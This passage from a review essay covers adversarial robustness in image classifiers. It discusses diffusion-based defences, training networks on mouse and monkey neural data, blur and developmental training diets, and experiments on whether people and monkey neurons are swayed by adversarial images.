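The classifier outputs the label with the lowest average error, so if the averages are 0.110 for "cat" and 0.114 for "dog", it outputs "cat". The differences between labels can be small compared with the random variation between noisy copies, so the classifier usually needs many copies. Comparing the labels on the same noise makes the result more reliable.

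*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) reviews the progress of this method. An early version by Li and colleagues classified images more accurately than one version of CLIP, without any training for the task. Later work improved the weighting of noise levels and the choice of noise. But accuracy still depends on the kind of images and the noise levels used. Researchers have also studied accuracy much more than systematic mistakes, and good performance on clean images does not show that the classifier will resist attacks.

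Diffusion models can also clean an image before an ordinary network classifies it, which is called *purification*. This method adds enough noise to drown out a small perturbation, then uses the diffusion model to remove the noise. Predify similarly moves a network's activity towards its clean state, but purification works on the image itself and uses a much more powerful generative model. Adding more noise drowns out more of the perturbation but also destroys more of the object's detail.

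An approach that needs less computation is to train only a small classifier on features from inside a diffusion model. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) tested this on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and a set of photographs for object detection. The classifiers had some resistance to attacks without full adversarial training, but they were less accurate than the best adversarially trained networks on both clean and attacked images. Generative training therefore seems to provide useful features, but they do not replace direct training against attacks.

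### Attacks on the generative model, and its cost

A generative model also has gradients, so an attacker can include it in the attack. Against a purifier, the attacker looks for a perturbation that survives the cleaning. Against a diffusion classifier, the attacker tries to lower the error for the wrong label or raise it for the right one. The distance calculation limits the effect of a small perturbation on an exact search with well-separated categories, but purifiers and diffusion classifiers use learned approximations of that search, which may have weaknesses of their own.

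Randomness can make such attacks harder to run, but not impossible. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks have exposed weaknesses in diffusion purification that come from its reliance on randomness. RobustBench excludes defences that use random steps or an optimisation loop when classifying, because adaptive attacks often break them and testing them properly is difficult and takes a lot of computation. Diffusion classifiers and purifiers are therefore missing from the ranking that would make them easiest to compare with adversarial training, though their absence doesn't prove that they fail.

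A diffusion classifier that tests ten labels on 100 noisy copies needs 1,000 passes through a large network to classify one image. With ImageNet's thousand labels, it needs 100,000, unless it rules out most of the labels early. A PGD attack with 20 steps on the ten-label version would need 20,000 passes, each with a gradient calculation, so researchers may not have enough computing power to test the defence thoroughly. Predify, CNN-F and ORA need less computation because they make only a few corrections to a feedforward answer.

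*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* uses the diffusion model only during training, so the finished classifier needs a single pass per image, with no extra computation. If this works as well as checking each image, the benefit of a generative model would come from what the classifier learned, and robust vision would not require a generative check every time.

Many of the encouraging results come from digits or small pictures. Vision Sciences Society's *How does the brain combine generative models and direct discriminative computations* warns that visual inference methods that work on simplified tasks may not scale to real scenes, and calls for more natural and changing test images. Toosi and Issa's problems with CIFAR-10 are one example.

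Human vision also has a time limit. The extra 30 milliseconds that Kar et al. measured for challenge images might be enough for a few rounds of feedback, but they leave little time to search separately through every category a person knows. If people do check what they see against a generative model, they probably use a fast feedforward guess to narrow the possibilities to a few first.

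## The view that the training experience is wrong

V1 front ends, loops and generative models all change the network's design, but other researchers keep an ordinary design and change its training. A standard network learns only to name the objects in sharp, full-colour photographs, whereas an infant starts with blurred, low-contrast vision and learns to do much more than name things. Ilyas and colleagues had already made ordinary networks more robust by rebuilding their training images. The biological versions of this idea either train a network to respond to images as an animal's brain does or show it images as a child would see them.

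### Matching the mouse brain

Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, trained networks to copy the visual cortex of mice. They showed the mice 5,100 greyscale photographs from ImageNet and recorded about 8,000 neurons at once. They treated the responses to each photograph as a list of numbers and subtracted the average list. They then compared two photographs by the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 for the same pattern of activity and 0 for unrelated patterns.

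They then added a second loss to the usual one:

total loss = classification loss + α × similarity loss

similarity loss = (arctanh(similarity in the network) − arctanh(similarity in the mouse))²

The classification loss uses labelled CIFAR-10 images, and the similarity loss uses pairs of the photographs that the mice saw. α sets the weight of the similarity loss, and arctanh magnifies differences between values close to 1 or −1. If two photographs have a similarity of 0.8 in the network but 0.5 in the mouse, the arctanh values are 1.10 and 0.55. The similarity loss is then 0.30, and training will make the network's responses to the two photographs less alike.

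Neural responses are noisy, and the mice saw most of these photographs only once. Li, Brendel and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict the responses, and used its predictions instead of the recordings. The raw recordings did not give the same benefit.

Under the strongest Gaussian noise, a ResNet-18 trained with the mouse similarities classified about 50% of images correctly, while an ordinary one classified about 20% correctly. Two control networks scored in between. One was trained with the mouse similarities shuffled, so that they belonged to the wrong pairs of photographs, and the other with similarities from a layer of an ordinary VGG-19. The table shows the median size, over 1,000 images, of the smallest perturbation that made each network misclassify an image.

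| Similarities used in training | L∞ size | L2 size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| VGG-19 | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| Mouse, shuffled | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| Mouse | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

The mouse similarities gave the best protection, but the shuffled ones gave at least half of the improvement even though they contained no information about which photographs look alike to a mouse. The gains were also small. An adversarially trained network withstood L∞ perturbations of up to 0.029 (about 7/255), more than eight times the size that fooled the mouse-trained network.

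Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues retested the method in 2023 and found that it raised the average smallest perturbation needed for a successful attack from 1.34/255 to 3.09/255. They used targeted attacks, which need larger perturbations, so these figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

The method may not need mouse data. Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, found that the mouse similarities correlated at 0.83 with a simple comparison of the photographs' pixels. They kept the method but replaced each mouse similarity with 1 if the pixel similarity was above 0.8, −1 if it was below −0.8, and 0 otherwise. The resulting networks resisted Gaussian noise, a transfer attack and one black-box attack about as well as the networks trained with mouse data. Both kinds failed against SimBA, another black-box attack.

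Attias and colleagues ran no white-box attacks, so the two methods might still differ under stronger tests. But their version teaches the network to treat nearly identical images as the same and almost all other pairs as unrelated, which suggests that the mouse data had done the same. This training should help against small perturbations and requires no knowledge of the brain.

### Predicting the monkey brain

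Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, used recordings from macaques, whose vision is much closer to people's. They recorded 458 V1 neurons in two animals, which saw 24,075 greyscale images for 120 milliseconds each. A VGG-19 network had to classify images and also predict how strongly each neuron would respond, using the activity of one of its earlier layers:

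total loss = classification loss ÷ σ₁² + prediction loss ÷ 2σ₂² + log σ₁ + log σ₂

The prediction loss is the average squared error. The network learns σ₁ and σ₂ along with its weights, and a larger σ makes the corresponding loss count for less. The logarithms stop training from shrinking both losses just by increasing σ₁ and σ₂.

Li, Brendel and colleagues had considered this approach but preferred to match similarities. A prediction loss needs an extra step that converts the layer's activity into neural responses, and this step can compensate for differences between the network and the brain. A network could therefore predict the neurons well while organising its own features differently.

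Safarani and colleagues first checked that robustness can transfer between systems in this way. They trained the early layers of a network on corrupted images, then used those layers to simulate neural responses to clean images. A second network learned to predict the simulated responses and became nearly as robust as the first in most tests, although it never saw a corrupted image.

Real monkey data helped less. It improved accuracy on 9 of 14 corruptions, mainly noise, blur and digital damage, but not on weather effects, which had also been difficult for VOneNet. Shuffled responses gave no benefit, so here the gain did depend on what the neurons had responded to. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues found that the smallest perturbation that fooled a monkey-trained network averaged 2.64/255, compared with 1.93/255 for an ordinary network.

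Both experiments used V1, and copying a later area might work better. In 2022 Dapello, Kar and colleagues trained networks to match recordings from monkey IT. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2026) write in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* that this made the networks more resistant to attacks and their behaviour more like people's. The benefit of copying IT may be limited, since *Adversarially trained neural representations* (2022) argues that adversarially trained networks may already be as robust as IT neurons.

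### A preference for coarse detail

Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, that brain data help because they teach networks to rely on low spatial frequencies. To test this, they made hybrid images, each combining the coarse detail of one photograph with the fine detail of another from a different category. They varied the cutoff frequency between the two photographs and looked for the point where a network was equally likely to name either category. A low value means that the network relies on the coarse photograph even when little of it remains.

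On a scale where 1 is the highest frequency along either axis of the image, this point was 0.528 for an ordinary ResNet-18 and 0.371 for the mouse-trained one. Monkey data lowered it less for VGG-19, from 0.426 to 0.376. The perturbations that fooled the mouse-trained network also contained more coarse detail than those that fooled the ordinary one, but monkey data made little difference to this.

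The researchers found the same bias toward low frequencies in networks that had never been trained on brain data. On CIFAR-10, they compared six ordinary networks with seven trained adversarially and two trained to resist corruptions. All nine robust networks relied more on low frequencies than the ordinary ones did. Across all 15, the harder a network was to attack, the lower the frequencies of the smallest perturbations that fooled it tended to be.

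To test whether this preference alone could produce robustness, the researchers put a fixed blur in front of a ResNet-18 and trained it on clean images. The gradient passes through the blur, so an attacker can take it into account. With a blur of 1.5 pixels, the network still classified about 90% of clean images correctly and was about as robust as many of the specially trained networks.

They then varied the blur from 1 to 3 pixels and plotted each network's accuracy on corrupted images against its frequency preference. The other networks, except those trained specifically for corruptions, lay close to the curve formed by the blurred ones, so blurring could reproduce most of their performance on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Blurring explained less on ImageNet, where networks lay further from the curve. The adversarially trained ones did worse on corruptions than an ordinary network, despite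 preferring low frequencies. Too much blur lowered accuracy on both data sets.

This explanation makes the mouse results look like weaker evidence for imitating biology. Mice have poor eyesight. At the image sizes used in the two experiments, a typical mouse V1 neuron preferred stripes that repeat 2.7 times across the photograph, while a typical monkey neuron preferred about 16 repeats. The mouse data also improved resistance to attacks more, multiplying the average smallest perturbation needed to fool the network by 2.3, compared with 1.4 for the monkey data. The two experiments used different networks and images, so the comparison is rough. But data from the animal with worse vision seem to have helped more, perhaps because they trained the network to ignore fine detail. People see fine detail well, so ignoring it cannot be the whole reason that they resist perturbations.

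Safarani and colleagues had evidence that training on monkey data does more than teach a network to blur images. They searched for the image that best reproduced a layer's activity while limiting the image's total contrast, so that the contrast would go to the features the layer responds to most. For a noisy photograph, the monkey-trained network's reconstruction had clearer edges and less background noise than the original photograph filtered to match its mix of frequencies. The network also emphasised the parts of a scene that people tend to look at, although the researchers caution that this is only a correlation.

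### Training with blurred images

If blurring helps, ordinary experience might provide enough of it. People see blur all the time, outside the fovea and wherever the eye is out of focus. *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* (Jang and Tong, 2024) added blurred images to the training of eight convolutional networks. In the *strong-blur* version, each image was equally likely to be sharp or to have one of four levels of blur, up to 8 pixels. The *weak-blur* version imitated the amount of defocus people experience in everyday tasks such as making a sandwich, and left 69% of images sharp.

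Blur training improved accuracy on 14 of 19 corruptions. Training on strong blur helped with other kinds of blur, and also with pixel noise and JPEG compression, which had not appeared in training. Geirhos and colleagues had found less transfer than this between two kinds of noise. However, training on strong blur did not help with fog, snow or low contrast.

On pictures with conflicting shape and texture, strong-blur networks chose the shape more than 60% of the time. The weak-blur networks changed much less. This matters for the claim about people because the weak blur was closer to the defocus people experience. Jang and Tong justify the stronger blur by citing the low resolution of peripheral vision.

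There is only slight evidence that blur training protects against adversarial attacks. Under PGD attacks with an L∞ budget of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level, training with strong blur raised accuracy from 13.6% to 19.6%. Jang and Tong also tested whether recurrent connections add to the benefit of blur training. CORnet-S, which has such connections, gained no more than a feedforward network with a matching number of processing steps.

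### Growing up with poor vision

A baby's vision is blurred at first and sharpens later. In an earlier experiment, Jang and Tong trained networks in the same order, on images that gradually became sharper. The networks soon lost the ability to recognise blurred objects, which people retain. Jang and Tong therefore mixed blurred and sharp images throughout training in their later experiment.

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, went back to the developmental order but also changed contrast and colour. They collected measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and used them to process the training images. In one version, each pass through the training set represented two months of life. Three operations change with the network's simulated age:

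- **Sharpness.** The program blurs the image by an amount that depends on visual acuity at that age. For an image 224 pixels wide, acuity of 20/600 gives a blur of about 9 pixels, and normal adult acuity of 20/20 gives 0.3.
- **Contrast.** The program splits the image into wave patterns and deletes those too weak for someone of that age to see. The threshold falls as the simulated child grows.
- **Colour.** The program mixes the colour image with a grey copy. If colour sensitivity is at 40% of the adult level, the result is 40% colour and 60% grey.

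An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on 1.5 million photographs classified by shape rather than texture 34% of the time and labeled 63.0% of clean test images correctly. Developmental training tuned for accuracy raised these figures to 70% and 65.0%. A balanced version used shape 83% of the time but lost 4.3 points of accuracy. A version tuned for shape used it 90% of the time, close to the figure of about 96% for human adults.

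Lu and colleagues also trained networks with only some of the changes, to find out which ones mattered.

| What developed during training | Shape choices |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | 34% |
| Sharpness | 41% |
| Sharpness and colour | 44% |
| Contrast | 73% |
| Sharpness, contrast and colour | 85% |

Contrast had by far the largest effect, although earlier work had focused on blur. Lu and colleagues suggest that strong low-frequency waves carry an object's overall structure, while weak ones carry little more than uniform texture. Deleting weak waves therefore removes texture that blurring would leave.

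The order of the images mattered too. When the researchers used the same levels of degradation in random order, the network's preference for shape was weaker. At least for shape, this supports the developmental idea over the simpler explanation that varied training images help.

A network that prefers shape in these conflict pictures may still fail to recognise shapes elsewhere. In a test with object outlines hidden in the layout of a scene, such as a village arranged to look like a cat, an ordinary ResNet-50 named the shape 8.7% of the time. Training on pictures repainted in random styles gave 14.3%, and developmental training gave up to 36.2%.

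Under severe noise, blur and weather effects, the balanced network was about twice as accurate as the ordinary one, and it did even better on damage such as pixelation. But the 16 types of corruption tested included neither fog nor low contrast, which had caused trouble for adversarial training, VOneNet and blur training. The encouraging results on rain and snow therefore do not show that developmental training avoids this weakness.

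The attacks were also very weak. The largest budget tested was again 0.001, about a sixteenth of RobustBench's limit for ImageNet, and at that budget accuracy under PGD rose from 11% to 39%. Adversarially trained networks did well against these gradient attacks but worse than the developmental network on impulse noise and many other corruptions. Developmental training also took less than a quarter of the computing time. It therefore looks promising against corruptions, but its value against attacks of the usual size is unproven.

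### Whether robust networks are more like brains

If robustness comes from seeing as people do, more robust networks should resemble brains more closely. Some evidence from early visual areas supports this. Safarani and colleagues found that the versions of their network that predicted V1 best were also the most robust to corruptions. Jang and Tong's blur-trained networks predicted neural responses in monkey V1 and V2 better than ordinary networks did, but were no better at predicting those in V4 or IT.

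Qian and colleagues looked more closely at the later areas, using a measure called *decision variable correlation*. For images of cars and planes, for example, a program finds the direction in a monkey's neural activity that best separates the two categories, and records where each image falls along it. An image near the plane end is clearly a plane, and one in the middle is doubtful. The program does the same with a network's activity, then correlates the two sets of positions within each category. A high correlation means that the same planes are clear or doubtful for both the monkey and the network.

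Noise in the recordings would lower this correlation even if the monkey and the network worked identically, so Qian and colleagues correct for it:

corrected correlation = measured correlation ÷ reliability

The reliability estimate comes from splitting the neurons, and the network's units, into halves and checking how well the halves agree. If the measured correlation is 0.2 and the reliability is 0.5, the corrected value is 0.4.

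The recordings covered V4 and IT in two macaques, with 100 neurons from each animal and 3,200 images in eight categories.

| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| Monkeys with 43 ordinary ImageNet networks | 0.29 |
| Monkeys with 9 adversarially trained networks | 0.27 |
| Monkeys with 13 networks trained on larger data sets | 0.24 |
| Adversarially trained networks with one another | 0.69 |

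Adversarial training made the networks much more like one another but no more like the monkeys. Among the ordinary networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy were less like the monkeys (correlation −0.70). Two animals and 200 neurons are a small sample, but the difference between monkeys and networks is large.

These results seem to contradict *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, which reported that networks trained on more data made more human-like mistakes. Qian and colleagues think the earlier paper's measure partly explains the disagreement. It compares right and wrong answers, and the score is low whenever the two sets of answers differ greatly in accuracy. A network that becomes better at recognising distorted images can therefore score as more human-like just because its accuracy is closer to a person's.

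The categories a network learns may matter more than its robustness for how closely it resembles biological vision. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) reports on hundreds of networks that differed only in how many categories they had to learn. Networks trained on as few as eight broad categories matched brain activity in people and macaques at least as well as networks trained on fine distinctions. They also matched people's judgements of which images look similar better than much larger models did. Learning to separate a hundred breeds of dog may therefore make a network less like the brain, which would fit the negative correlation with ImageNet accuracy.

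Reznik and colleagues compared adversarially trained networks with people. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures that two robust networks confidently classified differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two answers. On pictures made using a given network, that network's answer matched people's about half the time, whereas the majority answer among other participants matched a person's answer about 86% of the time.

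The networks had to average 50% agreement with people, because whenever two networks disagree over two answers, exactly one matches the person's choice. But a network with humanlike perception would have matched people's choices more often than the others, and none of the four did. A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the pictures. They matched individual people's choices 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not match people any better.

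Golan and colleagues had earlier found that people usually sided with the robust network when it disagreed with an ordinary one, so adversarial training seems to bring networks somewhat closer to human vision. Reznik and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to the training's narrow aim, which is to keep a network's answer steady within a small distance of each training photograph. The training does not directly specify where the boundaries between categories should lie in the much larger space beyond.

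## Whether people are fooled by adversarial images

Every biological remedy assumes that the brain resists the perturbations that fool networks. This could mean that the perturbations have no effect on people's answers, or only that people are much less sensitive to them than networks are. If people are affected, a perturbation that makes a network answer "cat" might push them slightly towards "cat" as well, or it might just make the picture harder to recognise.

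*SCOOTER* (2025) found that how well an adversarial image escaped people's notice was largely unrelated to how many of four networks it fooled.

Because nobody can compute a gradient through a person, experimenters have to make the images with networks and hope that the effect transfers.

### Images shown for a fraction of a second

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) attacked ten convolutional networks at once, because a perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to fool a new viewer. They also gave the networks a model of the retina that blurs the image away from the centre of gaze, so that the attack could not rely on detail a person would miss. The attack could change each pixel by up to 32/255 of the intensity range, which is eight times RobustBench's limit for ImageNet and large enough for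 people to notice.

The experiment had 38 participants. Each image appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by ten random masking patterns, and the participant pressed one of two buttons. A session used one pair of categories: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. There were four kinds of image:

- **Clean** photographs from the two categories.
- **Adversarial** photographs, perturbed towards the other category in the pair.
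- **Flipped** controls, with the same perturbation turned upside down before it was added. This keeps its strength and texture but breaks its alignment with the picture.
- **False** photographs of something else, such as an aeroplane, perturbed towards one of the two categories with a budget of 40/255. Neither button was correct.

People made more mistakes on the adversarial images than on the clean or flipped ones, although the difference from the flipped ones was borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05). On the false images, they chose the attack's target category more often than chance in all three pairs, so the perturbations did more than make the images harder to recognize.

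The effect on people was modest. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report that adversarial images raised participants' error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with flipped ones (95% confidence interval), in an experiment with the same design and the same number of participants for each pair. Elsayed and colleagues' attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time on two networks that had not been used to make the images, while the flipped versions changed fewer than 1.5% of the networks' answers.

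### Brief viewing and feedback

Elsayed and colleagues believed that the same images did not fool people who had more time, but their informal evidence consisted of their own inspection and an email survey of 13 participants. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) provide better support in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*. They attacked 14 networks at once to make human faces pass for monkey faces and vice versa, and showed people each image for 1.5 seconds. The changes had almost no effect on people's answers, even at a typical size of 28 out of 255 brightness levels.

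Lateral and top-down connections need time to act, so they might protect people who look at an image for longer. Elsayed and colleagues suggest this explanation. Alternatively, they suggest that people with more time may still be highly vulnerable, but to perturbations that attacks on feedforward networks do not find.

A simpler explanation, which doesn't require feedback, is that people are often unsure after 63 milliseconds, so a small perturbation can change many of their answers. Suppose the evidence for the right answer after a brief look is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and people make a mistake when it is negative. The error rate is then Φ(−1), or 16%. A perturbation that subtracts 0.25 from the evidence raises the error rate to Φ(−0.75), or 23%. If a longer look raises the mean to 3, the same perturbation raises it only from 0.13% to 0.30%, even though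 the person is just as sensitive to the perturbation.

The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it didn't vary the amount of feedback independently of the amount of evidence. The masking experiment by Kar et al. can't separate them either, because it didn't use adversarial images.

Extra viewing time may not completely remove the effect. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, the participants misclassified 13.5% of the adversarial images and 8.9% of the controls. The researchers point out that a perturbation this large can hide the parts of a picture that distinguish the two animals. This may also explain some of the effect under brief viewing.

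### Guessing the machine's answer

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) tested whether people could work out how a network had labeled an image. Many of the images were *fooling images*, which are meaningless patterns that a network confidently labels as objects. In the first experiment, 200 people saw 48 such patterns, each with the network's label and a random label from another pattern. People picked the network's label 74% of the time, and 98% of them did better than chance.

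Seven more experiments used coloured static, altered digits, photographs with a small altered patch, and computer-drawn objects. In most, participants were told to "think like a machine". But in one, they were asked only what a pattern looked like, choosing from 48 labels, and 90% of them still agreed with the network more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human and machine classification of adversarial images are closely related.

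Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that counting people who beat chance hides how rarely they agree. With 48 labels, the original analysis counted everyone with at least two matches as agreeing with the network, along with half of those with exactly one. Blind guessing produces two or more matches 26% of the time and exactly one 37% of the time, so a blindfolded group would have scored about 45%. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments agreed with the network on even half of the images. Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the results as average agreement:

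| Images and choices | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns, network's label or a random one | 74% | 50% |
| Patterns, network's first or second choice | 62% | 50% |
| Patterns, 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
| Coloured static, eight images | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine answers | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with an altered patch, two labels | 73% | 50% |
| Computer-drawn objects, two labels | 60% | 50% |

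Agreement also varied widely between images. A pattern labelled "chainlink fence" looked like one, but agreement was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 patterns.

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using colour and rough shape to rule out unlikely labels. For example, a network classified a glowing orange curve as a volcano. A random alternative is easy to reject, but a lighter, a missile and a table lamp can also have a glowing orange curve. When all the labels for ten patterns were plausible in this way, people's agreement with the network fell from 49.8% with random labels to 28.5%, where chance was 25%. The network had chosen its labels from a thousand categories with over 99% confidence.

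The choice of images mattered just as much. Replacing the most recognisable pattern in each category with the least recognisable one made by the same method lowered agreement from well above chance to below chance. Dujmović and colleagues had chosen these patterns and labels to make agreement difficult, so the near-chance figures are no more typical than the original ones. But if people and networks recognised the same features, agreement should not depend so heavily on which images were chosen.

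Most of these experiments provide little evidence about whether small perturbations fool people. The fooling images had no correct answer, and in the digit experiment participants could not choose the original digit. Agreement in that experiment was only five points above chance.

### Small perturbations and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues used a more sensitive test for small perturbations. They showed participants two versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like a given category. Both versions showed the same object, so participants could not choose between them just by identifying it. The perturbation budgets were 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels out of 255, a range that includes RobustBench's limits. Each of the three main experiments had almost 400 participants. The table gives the 95% confidence interval for how far people's choices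 shifted in the direction the networks predicted, averaged over the budgets.

| The two versions | Shift from 50% | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One made more typical of its own category, one less | 3 to 5 points | The attack may sharpen or blur the picture |
| One perturbed towards a wrong category, one with that perturbation mirrored | 5 to 7 points | The correctly aligned version looks more distorted |
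| Each perturbed towards a different wrong category | 5 to 7 points | The question sounds absurd |

The last experiment is the most convincing because people could not have produced its result by always picking the more distorted picture. In some blocks of trials, they might see two copies of a photograph of an omelette and have to say which looked more like a cat. In others, they judged the same pair for the other category and tended to choose the other copy. A further check on the mirrored-perturbation experiment also found that people were not choosing by distortion.

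Even at 2/255, half of RobustBench's limit for ImageNet, the shift was reliable but small, about a fifth of the standard deviation between participants. When people classified single images instead of comparing pairs, they made relatively few mistakes even at 16/255. A perturbation can therefore influence which image people prefer in a close comparison without changing what they think the picture shows. This also explains why Yuan and colleagues saw almost no effect.

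Networks without a brain-like design could also predict people's choices. Perturbations from a transformer, which combines information from across the whole image at once, influenced people at least as much as those from a convolutional network of similar accuracy. In direct comparisons, people more often chose the transformer's image as the better example of the target category. The transformer's perturbations also followed the edges of objects more closely. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same subtle patterns in natural images. This fits the idea of Ilyas and colleagues that perturbations contain real evidence about categories, but suggests that people are at least somewhat sensitive to that evidence.

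### Perturbations made with robust networks

The perturbations described so far came mostly from ordinary networks. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared such perturbations with ones from adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose from nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab.

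The largest L2 budget in the main comparison was 30 for images of 224 by 224 pixels, about a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs. Random noise of this size hardly affects people, and perturbations from the ordinary network hardly affected them either. But with perturbations from a network adversarially trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. In a targeted version, people chose the target category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Blending in part of a photograph from the target category, within the same budget, did not have this effect.

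It is debatable whether this counts as fooling people. An L2 budget of 30 lets an attacker change every colour value by about 20 levels, or change the values in a 34-by-34-pixel square by half their full range, which is enough to draw a small animal. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) had warned a year earlier in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological* that L2 budgets above 20 make it trivial to change people's answers by pasting in an object. Michael Lee and James DiCarlo worked on both studies. The budget of 32/255 in the first experiment with brief viewing can reach an L2 size of 48.7, so the warning applies there too.

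The effect was about the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds. If extra time for feedback protected people in general, the effect should have shrunk with longer viewing. But no mask followed the images, so the brain could keep processing even the shortest ones after they disappeared. A simpler explanation is also possible. The perturbation may have added part of a new object, in which case people were describing the altered picture correctly.

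Either way, the experiment weakens the common assumption that a small L2 distance guarantees that people see the same thing in both images. It also shows that the network used to make the images matters greatly, because a researcher who had tried only the ordinary network would have concluded that people resist every perturbation of this size.

### Neurons in the monkey brain

Recordings from monkeys allow a more direct attack, because a network can learn to predict the neurons that the researcher wants to influence. Guo and colleagues recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's IT cortex, each picking up the activity of several neurons, and repeated this procedure over six days:

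1. Use an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to predict how each site responds to an image.
2. Run PGD on this stand-in to find a perturbation that should greatly change the site's response.
3. Show the monkey the clean and perturbed images for 100 milliseconds each, and record the real responses.
4. Retrain the stand-in on those responses for the next day.

An L2 change of 1 is smaller than turning one black pixel white. People asked whether a perturbed image differed from the original were right 51% of the time, with chance at 50%, but the recorded sites responded to changes this small. On average, a change of about 4 was enough to make a site respond as strongly to a picture from its least preferred category as it did to its favourite category. With a change of 10, the sites averaged 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for their favourite categories. The altered pictures usually did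 not look like those categories.

Units in an ordinary ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's sites, relative to their normal range of responses. Units in adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the sites. The monkey's measured sensitivity is a minimum estimate, because the attacks on the network units used their exact gradients, while those on the monkey used an imperfect stand-in. As the stand-in improved between the second and sixth days, the effect of the smallest perturbations grew by a factor of 2.7.

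Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, extended this to groups of about ten sites in three macaques. With nearly invisible perturbations, they could raise the activity of one chosen site beyond its natural range while changing the others much less. They could also produce a chosen pattern of activity across several sites.

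These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the ventral stream filters out small perturbations before they reach IT. But sensitive neurons do not necessarily mean that the monkey is fooled, because recognising an object draws on many neurons, and IT has about ten million. Guo and colleagues suggest that either recognition is less robust than it seems, or some unknown mechanism corrects the errors across the population or in a later brain area. Gaziv and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that many different patterns of IT activity correspond to the same perception. Neither experiment tested whether the monkeys' judgements changed.

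Yuan and colleagues fitted a network to 22 face-selective neurons in one monkey, then used it to alter human faces so that the neurons would respond as they normally do to monkey faces. When the largest changes were allowed, a classifier using the neurons' responses labelled 19% of the altered faces as monkeys. In separate tests with people, similar methods could change answers where attacks on ordinary networks had failed. But the changes to the images were easy to see, and for some kinds of picture, simply blending in an image from the target category worked better.

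### Why nobody can attack a person directly

An attacker can observe a person's answers but not the gradient behind them. Estimating the gradient by changing each of the 150,528 colour values in an ImageNet picture separately would take 150,528 answers, or about 84 hours at one every two seconds. This would give a single gradient step, and each answer would be too noisy to reveal the effect of a tiny change. More efficient black-box attacks need fewer answers, but still far more than a volunteer can give.

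Researchers can instead design attacks using a network that predicts brain responses, but the results depend on which network they use. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, used 14 networks to predict brain scans of people looking at photographs. The networks predicted the scans about equally well, yet perturbations too faint to see changed their predictions drastically, and a perturbation made for one network often failed on the others. Adversarially trained networks were more stable, and their perturbations transferred better. Reznik and colleagues cite recent work by Prince and colleagues that also found adversarially trained networks better for controlling neurons. If an attack designed with an ordinarily trained network fails on a person, the cause may be that the network is a poor model of the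 brain.

An attack loses much of its power even with a very good stand-in. Gaziv and colleagues simulated the monkey's neurons with units from their own network. Even with as many training images as ImageNet contains, the attacks were only a fifth as efficient as the stand-in predicted.

Networks also match people's choices more often on pictures that were not made to attack them. The four robust networks that Reznik and colleagues targeted matched people only about half the time on pictures made to attack them, but 65% to 72% of the time on pictures made to make other networks disagree. People always have the advantage of not being targeted. Reznik and colleagues repeat Kriegeskorte's 2015 suggestion that each person may have individual weaknesses that remain hidden because nobody can search for them.

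A complete wiring diagram would not automatically remove the problem. FlyNet copies a fly's wiring, but some of its parameters came from training, so the attacks by Garcia-Duran and colleagues used the model's gradient, not the fly's. For people, Guo and colleagues propose a more practical experiment, repeating their daily cycle of attacking and retraining with people's answers instead of neural recordings.

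### How large the difference is

The results at 2/255 show that people are not completely immune to adversarial images. They only weakly support the claim that people and networks err in the same direction. In the three experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues, the correlation across images between people's shifts and those of a network not used to make the images was between 0.13 and 0.29. Most of what determines a network's mistake on a particular image therefore does not sway people.

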